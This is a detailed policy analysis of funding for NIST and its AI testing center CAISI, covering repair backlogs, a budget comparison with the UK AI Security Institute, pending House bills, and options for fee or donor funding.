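Operating costs hardly change from year to year, so repairs absorb nearly all of any increase or cut in funding. In FY2026, Congress raised funding for NIST's own buildings by 46%, from $87.8 million to $128.0 million, which more than doubled the amount left for repairs. The FY2027 request would return funding for these buildings to $87.8 million, a 31% cut that would reduce repair funding by 55%.

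NIST could clear a $678 million repair backlog in about nine years at $75 million a year, or in 20 years at $33.9 million a year. Both estimates assume that prices stay the same and nothing else breaks. The $33.9 million includes $5.5 million for emergency repairs, which may go to new failures instead of the existing backlog.

NIST plans to absorb the cut by delaying lower-priority projects and spreading others over more years, while continuing urgent safety work. It listed six uses for the money:

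| Planned for FY2027 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Building controls in the Advanced Measurement Laboratory | 8.6 |
| Heating, ventilation and air conditioning | 7.7 |
| Emergency repairs | 5.5 |
| Elevators in two research buildings | 5.5 |
| Roofs and waterproofing | 4.0 |
| Fire alarms and other safety work | 2.6 |

The largest item is for the Advanced Measurement Laboratory, one of NIST's best buildings. It opened in 2004 with strict control of temperature, humidity and vibration, but its control systems already need upgrading. The House committee's bill would provide the requested $87.8 million, according to Gates and Szakal.

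A National Academies study committee recommended spending $120 million to $150 million a year on maintenance and repairs and another $300 million to $400 million a year on major renovations and new buildings, for at least 12 years. The FY2027 request would provide between 16% and 21% of the combined amount.

These targets came from a draft plan by NIST's facilities office, which had an interest in a large budget. They include space for new research programs as well as repairs to existing buildings. But the outside committee found the cost estimates reasonable for early planning and thought the maintenance figure might be much too low.

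In March 2026 Vanek rated NIST's maintenance funding as "aligned" with the study's target, because the $128 million for FY2026 falls within the target range of $120 million to $150 million. But that range is in 2022 dollars, and prices have risen by more than 7% since then, so the FY2026 funding is below the range after adjusting for inflation. The FY2027 request would fall well short even without that adjustment.

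### Construction money for other institutions

Congress assigned two thirds of the FY2026 construction account, $257.9 million, to outside institutions for buildings that NIST does not own. It assigned $128.0 million to NIST's own campuses, so the account's total makes their funding look more generous than it was. The outside recipients include the University of Kansas Cancer Center, a health research building at the University of Kentucky and a design center at the Maryland Institute College of Art, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*.

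NIST planned to award $255.3 million of this in grants and spend the remaining $2.6 million on staff and other costs, including four positions for contract and grant specialists. As with the funding for outside research projects, NIST could not use this money to repair its own buildings.

The sum would have covered more than a third of NIST's repair backlog. But Congress would not necessarily have given NIST the money if there had been no outside projects. Members requested these buildings for their own states and districts, and most have little reason to spend the same money on a utility plant in Maryland.

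### The institute's offices

Some of the institute's staff may use the Gaithersburg campus, but NIST tells job applicants that the institute has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, neither of which is on a NIST campus. A flood in the Gaithersburg headquarters building would therefore do little direct harm to the institute's work.

The cost of those offices is hard to find in the budget. For FY2027, NIST lists only $218,000 in rent for the program covering AI, quantum science and biotechnology, and it requested no extra rent for CAISI's 34 new posts. Either the existing offices have room for the new staff, or another part of NIST or the Commerce Department pays for the space.

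The institute probably helps pay for NIST's campuses, even though its staff seldom use the laboratories there. NIST covers part of the cost of running its buildings through an internal charge on research spending, and the National Academies found that it had come to rely more heavily on this charge over 20 years. If the institute pays the charge at the same rate as other programs, some of its $10 million goes toward heating and cleaning the laboratories.

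Decaying facilities also put off the strongest job candidates, according to AIP's account of a panel review of NIST's physics laboratories. Poor buildings are a weaker explanation for the AI institute's hiring difficulties, since an AI researcher who takes a job in San Francisco does not have to work in a 1960s laboratory. Low pay and rapid turnover of directors are more likely causes.

### Computers and secure rooms

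Testing AI models requires a lot of computing, but NIST does not publish a separate figure for the institute's computing costs. The clearest evidence of them is a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund in 2024. According to GSA, NIST's director at the time said the award would speed up the development of testing capabilities. In FY2025, NIST's research account received $4.3 million from GSA for "IT modernization", which may have been part of that award.

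The FY2027 request has no line for computing either. Of the $16.1 million increase for CAISI, NIST assigned $1.8 million to equipment, $1.9 million to communications, utilities and similar charges, and $2.1 million to services from outside suppliers. Even if CAISI spent all three amounts on computing, the total would be $5.9 million. CAISI might also get some computing through its research contracts, for which NIST requested another $3.0 million.

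The institute's computing costs depend on which models it tests. An American company can often run its unreleased model on its own machines and give the testers access over a network. The institute needs its own or rented computers to securely run a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Testing more Chinese models would therefore raise computing costs more than testing the same number of additional American ones.

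Renting computing also lets the institute avoid the weaknesses of NIST's campuses. A large cluster of AI chips needs steady power and cooling, and the National Academies' study found that the utility plants at both sites had no spare capacity. The Gaithersburg plant could not provide backup power to the laboratories. NIST would probably have to finish repairing that plant before the institute could have its own data center there. The institute is unlikely to build one soon, since its budget is at most $28 million.

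Secure rooms may be harder to replace. In May 2026 NIST said that its agreements with AI companies supported testing in classified environments and that developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Staff need approved rooms and networks for classified work, and they must protect unreleased models from theft even when the work is unclassified. None of the six FY2027 building projects is for secure workspace or a computer room.

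The institute can probably borrow any classified space it lacks from the national security agencies it already works with, but it would have to fit its tests around their schedules and security rules. The amount of classified space the institute has of its own is not publicly known.

NIST's old laboratories could affect the institute most directly in biology. Testing whether a model helps someone carry out a laboratory procedure may require a working laboratory, and the National Academies found that unstable temperature and humidity had prevented NIST researchers from making critical measurements in biotechnology. If the people in NIST's 150 biotechnology posts lose the typical 20% of their time to faulty buildings, that equals 30 full-time jobs, which is probably more than the institute's staff.

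## Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, has a planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million) for 2026–27. In November 2026, an Associated Press story on ABC News put the US institute's $10 million a year at about one eighth of the UK figure. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio depends heavily on what is counted. The UK spends only one and a half times as much if the US figure includes all of NIST's AI work, and perhaps 12 times as much once new British funding arrives.

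### What the UK institute receives

Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding level for the rest of the decade if the need continued. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The £100 million was initial funding, not an annual budget. The yearly figures are clearer from 2025–26 (the British financial year runs from April to March). The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which gave it £66 million for that year. DSIT (2025) then planned for £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £240 million in total.

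The £60 million a year comes from the same £240 million that appears in reports of the government's 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million came out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan.

The settlement cut the institute's budget by 9% from its 2025–26 level, and DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. If inflation is 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about 6% less than in 2026–27.

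In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The finance minister, John Healey, included the sum in his Budget four days later (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, though it was more precise about other items in the package, such as £10 million "per year" to study AI's effects on jobs. The Next Web's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) lists £23 million "over three years" for an AI Economics Institute but gives no period for the AI Security Institute's money. The institute will probably spend it by March 2030, when the current plans end. Since the announcement came halfway through 2026–27, most of the spending would then fall in the three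 years from April 2027, at about £40 million a year.

### The ratio year by year

The dollar figures below use a single rate of $1.34 to the pound, so that currency movements do not affect the trend. The rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted the £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. The table pairs each British fiscal year with the US fiscal year ending in the same calendar year, although the two overlap by only six months.

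| UK year | UK institute, £ million | UK institute, $ million | US institute, $ million | UK ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25, if the first £100 million lasted two years | 50 a year | 67.0 | About 10 a year | 6.7 |
| 2025–26 | 66 | 88.4 | 10 (FY2026) | 8.8 |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 80.4 | 10 (FY2027 at the stopgap rate) | 8.0 |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 80.4 | 27 (FY2027 if Congress grants the request) | 3.0 |

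The first row is a rough guide, because Congress set no figure for FY2025 and the row assumes an even split of the £100 million. The Associated Press's figure of one eighth matches the third row. The ratio in that row would be 7.5 at $1.25 to the pound and 8.4 at $1.40, so a different exchange rate would not change it much.

None of these rows includes the £120 million. Its effect depends on the missing number of years:

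| If the UK institute spends the £120 million over | Its yearly budget, £ million | In $ million | Ratio to $10 million | Ratio to $27 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 180 | 241.2 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| Three years, from April 2027 | 100 | 134.0 | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Four years, from April 2026 | 90 | 120.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The UK institute is unlikely to spend the funding in a single year, since it would have to triple its spending and then cut it back. On either of the longer schedules, it would have between four and five times as much as its US counterpart even if Congress granted the full FY2027 request. Without that increase, it would have 12 or 13 times as much.

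### Staff, pay and computing

DSIT (2026) put the UK institute's technical staff at more than 100, compared with perhaps two dozen staff in total at the US institute. On those numbers, the UK institute has four to five times as many people but eight times the budget.

Higher pay does not account for the difference. In 2025 the UK institute's job advertisements offered up to £145,000 ($194,300) for the most senior technical grade, almost exactly the top of the ordinary US federal scale. About £69,000 of that was an ordinary civil service salary, and the rest was a special allowance for technical skills. AI companies pay more in London too, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute had been effective at bringing technical talent into government.

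Even if 100 technical employees all earned the maximum, their pay would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £60 million. The rest has to cover pensions, other staff and offices, but that still leaves a lot for computing, contracts and grants. The US institute has much less money for these, with under $1 million a year for computing at the think tanks' rates.

The UK institute can also use computers funded by other parts of the government. In 2023 ministers promised its predecessor priority access to a new national computing network for AI research. The network's largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. When recruiting, the institute advertises its computing resources and priority access to leading models.

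This has allowed it to work on a larger scale. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, and had published a report on trends in their abilities. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its open-source software for running tests, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Other governments therefore get some of the benefit of British spending for free.

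### Does the comparison match like with like?

The US and UK governments divide AI work differently among their agencies. A fair comparison must cover the same activities in both countries, which is only partly possible with the published budgets.

The UK institute gives grants to outside researchers as well as funding its own staff. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one such program, worth £5 million, with awards of up to £200,000 per project. The £60 million probably includes such grants, since the ministry's plans have no separate line for them. Subtracting £5 million from a single year would reduce the ratio from 8.0 to 7.4. But the US institute also pays for outside research, so removing grants from the British side alone would overcorrect.

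Counting computing, by contrast, raises the ratio. The government budgeted for expanding the national computing network separately from the institute's £240 million, so the £60 million leaves out most of the cost of machines such as Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million. If it lasts five years and the institute uses a tenth of it, the institute receives the equivalent of another £4.5 million a year, and the ratio rises to 8.6. The tenth is an assumption, because the institute's actual share is not public.

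The UK-to-US ratio varies modestly with the figure used for the US institute itself. It is 7.3 with NIST's figure of $11 million and 5.4 with Transformer's $15 million, which includes half of the temporary loan from the Technology Modernization Fund.

Including NIST's other AI work changes the comparison the most. The UK institute's funding is only about one and a half times the $55 million minimum for all of NIST's AI work.

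This broader measure has some merit, because NIST's other laboratories write standards and develop benchmarks, and the Treasury listed technical standards among the purposes of the £120 million. Counting only CAISI's $10 million leaves out American work of a kind that the UK institute does, or will soon do, within its own budget.

But much of NIST's other AI work has little to do with testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. The UK also funds AI research outside its institute. In 2024 it doubled its investment in the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science and AI, to £100 million, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. The added £50 million was spread over five years. If the full £100 million covers a similar period, it adds £20 million a year to the UK total and raises the broader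 ratio from 1.5 to 1.9.

| What the comparison counts (UK 2026–27 plans, without the £120 million) | UK, $ million | US, $ million | UK ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two institutes, as the Associated Press compared them | 80.4 | 10 | 8.0 |
| UK institute without a £5 million grants program | 73.7 | 10 | 7.4 |
| UK institute plus a tenth of Isambard-AI | 86.4 | 10 | 8.6 |
| US institute at NIST's figure | 80.4 | 11 | 7.3 |
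| US institute with half of the modernization loan | 80.4 | 15 | 5.4 |
| UK institute against all of NIST's AI work | 80.4 | 55 | 1.5 |
| UK institute and Turing Institute against all of NIST's AI work | 107.2 | 55 | 1.9 |

The table leaves out spending on AI testing by the US Energy Department and the intelligence agencies because there appears to be no public figure for it. This spending could be large, since the Energy Department has some of the world's fastest computers and the National Security Agency now has a leading role in cyber testing. These agencies would have to spend about $70 million a year on testing AI models to close the gap between the institutes.

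That might well be true, but then the British total should include the UK's security agencies and its new AI defense programs. Besides the money for the institute, the October Budget contained £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to rogue AI agents, £70 million for a center to find software weaknesses, £60 million for cyber defense and £165 million for biosecurity, according to Koopman. These total £335 million, or about $449 million, nearly three times the institute's increase. Not all of this money is for testing models, but the same is true of much American security spending on AI.

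A reasonable estimate is therefore that the UK spends eight times as much as the United States, give or take one, on a specialist institute for testing advanced models. This ratio is a poor guide to what each government spends on understanding AI as a whole, where the gap is probably much smaller and the United States might even spend more.

The US economy is nearly eight times as large as Britain's, so the UK spends roughly 60 times as much on its institute as the US does, in proportion to its economy. This adjustment makes the US figure look worse than it should, because a test of a new model costs about the same whichever government runs it, and a larger country does not have to test each model more often.

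### Why the UK has more

The US and UK institutes differ in who decides their funding and how long each decision lasts. Neither has a founding law, so the lack of one does not explain the difference. UK ministers created their institute by announcement, as the US commerce secretary did.

The British Treasury agrees on a budget for several years with each ministry, which divides the total among its programs. Parliament still has to approve the ministry's spending every year, as DSIT explains in its memorandum on the 2025–26 budget. But the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, which almost never rejects a request for money. Once the Chancellor has announced £120 million for the institute, the institute will very probably receive it. By contrast, a US president's request for $17 million more for CAISI goes to two congressional committees, which can ignore it.

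The UK institute also learns its budget earlier. In October 2025, it had planning figures for the four years starting the following April, while CAISI's managers were still waiting for a figure for the fiscal year that had just begun. Earlier notice makes it easier to offer a researcher a three-year post or sign a long contract for computing.

In both countries, unspent money can remain available after the financial year ends. British ministries can carry some of their budgets into the next year with the Treasury's agreement, as DSIT did from 2025–26 to 2026–27. NIST's research money does not expire.

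The British system gives the institute's funding limited protection. DSIT called its multi-year figures "a guide" and reserved the right to move money between years and to cut programs that were not delivering results. It could shrink the institute without approval from a parliamentary committee. A new government could also cut the institute at the next spending review, or sooner. The institute kept its funding when Labour replaced the Conservatives because ministers from both parties wanted it, much as the US institute survived the change from Biden to Trump.

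Multi-year budgets let the UK institute plan ahead, but they don't explain its larger funding, which is partly due to how much it started with. Sunak made AI safety a personal priority and gave the taskforce £100 million before it had many staff. The US institute started with $10 million. Both countries used those first sums as the base for later budgets.

The UK can also find money for its institute more easily. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that its ministry plans to spend on research over four years. CAISI's $10 million is 1.2% of the much smaller budget for NIST's laboratories, so an increase takes a more noticeable amount from the other programs in that budget. Still, the US does not neglect measurement science in general. NIST's laboratories received $843.9 million in FY2026, nearly five times what the UK planned for its National Measurement System,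 the network of laboratories that does similar work.

### Should the US match the UK?

The argument for matching the UK's spending is that both institutes test the same models for many of the same dangers. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government has at least as much reason as the British government to know what their models can do. If the UK finds $80 million a year worthwhile, the argument goes, the United States is spending too little. OpenAI, whose models the US institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News, though that is not a request for parity with the UK.

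The argument also depends on the UK institute's results coming from its budget. This is plausible for the amount of testing, since a staff of more than 100 can examine more models, in more depth, than a staff of two dozen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. There is little public evidence of similar findings by CAISI.

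The UK institute has published the kind of assessment of Chinese models that Congress wanted from NIST. In a study of cyber skills, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The same money would not necessarily produce the same public results in Washington, because the White House limits what CAISI may publish.

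The link between money and access to models is weaker still. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, makes an Australian version of the argument, that the UK receives early access because it funds its institute so well. Australia's institute has $30 million (presumably Australian dollars) over four years, a sixteenth of the British level by the article's count, and had no chance to test Anthropic's Mythos before release. But CAISI has early access to models from several leading developers on $10 million a year. Being part of the US government seems to matter more than budget size, at least with American companies.

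In autumn 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The UK institute lost its access for 17 days despite its eightfold advantage in funding. It has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, and would need an act of Parliament to gain that power.

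The US institute has no such legal power either, so matching the British budget would leave it just as dependent on the companies' cooperation. It would still be in a stronger position than the UK, because most of the developers are in the US and no foreign government is likely to obstruct it.

Another reply is that the United States can rely on British work. The two institutes already publish joint assessments, and American evaluators can use Inspect for free. Sharing the work makes sense for public models, which either institute can test. It is riskier for secret models, because US agencies will not tell a foreign institute everything they know about weapons, and the 17-day interruption showed how quickly politics can affect the arrangement. British testers also cannot test new models if the White House withholds them.

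Copying the UK institute may also be a mistake when its own supporters want to change it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it can no longer assume it will get early access, and that it should do more to build up Britain's private testing industry and to study how to verify what AI agents do. They also warn against spreading its technical staff across too much work. An American institute would not need to copy all of this, since other parts of NIST and other US agencies already work on standards and fund outside research.

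Matching the UK's budget would cost about $80 million a year, nearly three times the FY2027 request and 11% of the laboratory money in the House bill. If the new £120 million raises the British budget to £100 million a year, matching it would cost $134 million, even with no change in the US institute's work. The British budget is good evidence that a government can use $80 million a year to test AI, but weaker evidence that the US institute needs that amount, which depends on the tasks Congress and the president want it to carry out.

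## How much the institute should get

Proposals for the institute's yearly budget run from $10 million to $155 million. Most would have the institute test advanced models, but they differ on how much testing it should do and whether it should also oversee the companies that build the models.

### The sums in the bills

In 2026, House members wrote three texts that would have established the institute in law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the smallest sum. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Bill Sponsor lists as H.R. 8516, would authorize $10 million for FY2027, the maximum Congress already allows. It names no sum for later years, although the center would last for six years. The bill also makes the center's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would not have to set it up if Congress provided no money.

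The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) proposes the largest sum, $100 million a year for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it in a discussion draft dated June 2. The sum is a poor guide to the cost of the institute's present work because it would fund a different kind of office. The draft gives the center 27 duties, including licensing the private organizations that would audit AI developers, and the money would also cover the draft's rules on safety plans and incident reports.

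Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, on June 18 with Science Committee chairman Brian Babin and three other members (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year and forbid the center to regulate anyone.

| | H.R. 8516 | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized per year | $10 million | $20 million | $100 million |
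| Fiscal years | 2027 | 2027–2032 | 2027–2029 |
| Total | $10 million | $120 million | $300 million |
| Fees on companies | No | No | Yes |
| Center expires after | 6 years | 5 years | 3 years |

The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is less than the $27 million or $28 million the president requested for FY2027. A week later, the bill's author and the committee's chairman both made clear that they wanted more.

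### The markup of June 25

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363 with nine other AI bills. Babin, a Texas Republican, discussed the center's funding in his opening remarks. Roll Call reported that he supported a higher amount but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work with the sponsors on the amount.

Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He argued the center would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed and the amount should be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

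The *AI Security and Innovation Act* would let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 scientists and engineers as much as the vice president's official salary. A second amendment from Obernolte would have removed the limit of 15. He withdrew it too, acknowledging that he did not know the right number.

The two amendments complemented each other. Using the Institute for Progress's figure for cost per employee, $20 million would pay for about 44 people, so 15 of the higher salaries would cover about a third of the staff. With $100 million, the center could employ about 220 people, and 15 higher salaries would cover only 7% of them.

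Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew a third amendment on money. The House Science Committee summarized it only as one that "authorizes appropriations and reimbursement of loans". The loan was probably the institute's award from the Technology Modernization Fund.

The committee gave the center more work but left the funding unchanged. By voice vote, members added duties covering standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research themselves. They then approved the bill 29 to 0.

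The committee never voted on the $100 million, so the withdrawal does not show that members opposed it. Babin's remark suggests that he feared a large number would reduce support for the bill later. Obernolte himself has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page.

The bill offers only a weak way to determine how much funding the center needs. It would allow the commerce secretary to study the question but not require it. It would require a yearly report to the House and Senate science committees on the center's budget and staffing gaps, which would at least give Congress one official figure each year.

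### What has happened to the bills since

The House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. H.R. 8516 does not appear to have advanced since Lieu introduced it.

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four other members. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a national framework for the most advanced models. The bill omits the $100 million, and none of the nine sections listed in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) authorizes funding.

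The bill also does not mention CAISI. It gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The post argues that an office with no authorized budget or special hiring powers would struggle to meet the deadline. The criticism is fair, although Congress could fund the office from Commerce's general appropriations, as it has funded the institute.

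The FRONTIER Act was still with two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Why an authorized sum is not money

Even if H.R. 9363 became law, the institute could not spend any of the $20 million until Congress appropriated it. The Science Committee writes authorizations, while the Appropriations Committee divides a limited total among programs. Appropriating $100 million for the institute would use nearly 14% of the laboratory money in the House's FY2027 bill, whereas authorizing that amount takes nothing from any other program.

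NIST knows the difference well. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for its subsidies to chip factories, also set rising funding levels for NIST through FY2027. Congress fell short of them from the start:

| NIST's laboratory work, $ million | Authorized | Provided | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 979.1 | 890.5 | 9% |
| FY2024 | 1,047.6 | 857.2 | 18% |

These figures leave out money for outside projects. The act authorized $1,651.6 million for the agency as a whole in FY2024, and NIST received $1,157 million for its own programs, 30% less. The authorized levels kept rising, but the laboratories' funding fell to $843.9 million in FY2026.

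If Congress gave the institute the same share of its authorized funding as it gave the laboratories in FY2024, the institute would receive $16.4 million from an authorization of $20 million, or $82 million from one of $100 million. However, appropriators do not cut every program equally, and they might treat a small office with support in both parties more generously.

The institute has received money every year without an authorization, so it does not need one to grow. A founding law would give it a firmer legal position and its supporters a number to cite, but that number could work against them if it were too low. An appropriator who wanted to refuse the president's $28 million request could point out that Congress had judged $20 million to be enough. The authorized amount would be a political rather than legal limit as long as the institute's money stayed inside NIST's lump sum.

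### What the work would cost

The best way to choose a figure is to work out what the institute has to do and price it, but few people have tried. The Institute for Progress took the tasks that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned to CAISI and estimated that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year, very close to the FY2027 request.

The Center for a New American Security's model, with a staff of 100, comes to $59 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged center called "CAISI+" that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

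| Proposal | Yearly cost, $ million | Setup cost, $ million | Average over five years, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited CAISI (Institute for Progress) | 26 | None given | 26 |
| Staff of 100 (Center for a New American Security) | 59 | None given | 59 |
| CAISI+, low estimate (FAS) | 67 | 155 | 98 |
| CAISI+, high estimate (FAS) | 155 | 275 | 210 |

Much of the difference comes from what each proposal would buy. CAISI+ would have its own high-security computing facilities, while the institute today can rent or borrow most of what it needs. Owning its facilities would make it less dependent on the companies and on other agencies, but would also commit the government to expensive equipment that ages quickly.

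Obernolte's $100 million happens to match the five-year average for the cheaper version of CAISI+. But he has not published a calculation, and at the markup he said he could not give an exact figure.

The evidence is therefore strongest for a budget in the high $20 millions. An independent estimate and NIST's request are for nearly the same amount, and both cover roughly the work CAISI already has. Congress could justify a budget of $60 million to $100 million if it wanted many more models tested, or if it gave the institute the auditing role in the June draft. But the institute could not use that much immediately, because it would have to grow from perhaps two dozen people to more than 200, and it already has trouble keeping staff.

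### The case for more

Supporters of a larger budget come from several political camps. On April 21, 2026, 26 organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group.

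They asked Congress to increase funding for both NIST and CAISI but did not name an amount. They based their argument on NIST's reputation as an impartial body with more than a century of experience in measurement, and also cited the wide use of its voluntary guide to managing AI risk. They wrote that reliable tests would help the public trust AI, help companies adopt it, and keep the United States ahead of its competitors.

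A letter that does not name a sum can attract more signatures, since a trade group and a safety charity may want very different budgets. Appropriators can also satisfy it more easily with very little money. Three weeks later, the House committee approved a bill that would cut the laboratories' funding by 14%.

The signers also started from a flattering number, NIST's $1.85 billion for FY2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation had welcomed that figure as a major increase in a January statement by MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, but almost all of the increase went to outside projects.

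Conservatives have made a similar case. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argued that CAISI had the right focus but needed more capacity. It appeared in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, on the day of the markup.

OpenAI wants CAISI to become the federal government's main authority on the safety of frontier models. Its *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* calls for permanent authorization and funding, and more flexible hiring. It also argues that Congress should strengthen the center before giving it significant new responsibilities. The Science Committee did roughly the opposite in June, when it added duties without changing the center's funding.

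The company would probably rather deal with one expert agency than with several less informed ones, so it has an interest in the outcome, but that does not make the advice wrong. An understaffed tester can delay a product launch or misread a result, and either would hurt careful developers as well as careless ones.

### The case for a small institute, or none

Few people in this debate openly call for abolishing the institute. Skeptics mostly question whether it should be given power and whether it can use more money well.

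When the draft Great American AI Act came out, some Republicans said that regulation could undermine innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Democrats objected to a provision that would have overridden state AI laws. The Republican objection applies to a center that licenses auditors and handles incident reports, but much less to H.R. 9363, which would keep model testing voluntary for companies.

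H.R. 9363 reflects a preference for a modest office. Transformer wrote that the bill would let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and a slightly larger budget, which might help it attract talent. On this view, a permanent office with $20 million could achieve more than a temporary one with $28 million, because good researchers would be more willing to join it. That is plausible, although the bill would close the center after five years unless Congress renewed it.

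Another argument is that other organizations can do the testing. The National Security Agency has taken on much of the work on cyber capabilities, and paying CAISI to build the same skills could waste money. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors, with a small government office to license them. But the security agencies publish little, and private auditors have no access to classified information about weapons unless the government provides it.

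More practically, an office without settled leadership may spend a sudden increase badly. The LessWrong post reports that Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, left at about the same time as its director, Chris Fall, and predicts that CAISI will not function particularly well in the near future. Even so, NIST's research money does not expire at the end of the year, so Congress could provide the increase now and let the institute spend it as it hires.

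### Money from companies and donors

The institute could also raise money outside the annual spending bill. The Great American AI Act draft would have let it charge fees to licensed auditors and to AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fees could not exceed the institute's costs and would go into a separate Treasury account, which the director could use without waiting for an appropriation.

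The developers could easily afford the fee. If five companies split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. For a company at that threshold, the fee would add about 0.6% to its AI development costs.

The obvious objection is that companies would be paying the institute that tests them. If it depended on a few companies for its salaries, it might hesitate to publish a damaging result about one of them. Credit rating agencies faced this criticism after the 2008 financial crisis, because banks had paid for the ratings of the risky securities they sold.

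Supporters of fees can reply that a developer could not switch to another government tester or refuse to pay a compulsory fee, whereas a bank could switch rating agencies. The draft would also have required the center to set its fees through a public rulemaking, so it could not quietly reward or punish one company. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992, and it still rejects some of those products.

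The FDA's experience also weakens this reply. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the industry helps negotiate the terms, including how fast the agency should work. AI companies could gain similar influence over the institute's priorities. Taxpayer funding does not guarantee independence either, since the White House restricted CAISI's publications while Congress was paying for them.

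If the institute charged a fee for each test, companies could save money by volunteering fewer models. A general charge on large developers would avoid this problem but create a smaller one, because American companies would pay for evaluations of their Chinese competitors.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps only a narrow power to charge fees and lets developers pay private auditors directly. This makes the conflict of interest worse, since a developer can choose its auditor and replace a strict one. To limit this conflict, the bill would bar a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. It would also require the organizations that assess the largest developers to disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office would report on that independence every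 year.

Gifts are a simpler but less reliable source of money. The law already lets the commerce secretary accept them for NIST's work. Some members of Congress have also proposed a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which could raise private money for NIST much as foundations do for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It could pay for fellowships, prizes or equipment faster than a federal agency can.

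A donor can stop giving after an unwelcome report, whereas a company must keep paying a compulsory fee. A foundation could refuse money from any company whose models the institute tests, but that would exclude many of the richest potential donors. Charities concerned about AI risk might replace some of that money, though their support would make the institute look partisan to the current administration. Private money would therefore suit fellowships and shared research tools better than the salaries of the people who judge the models.
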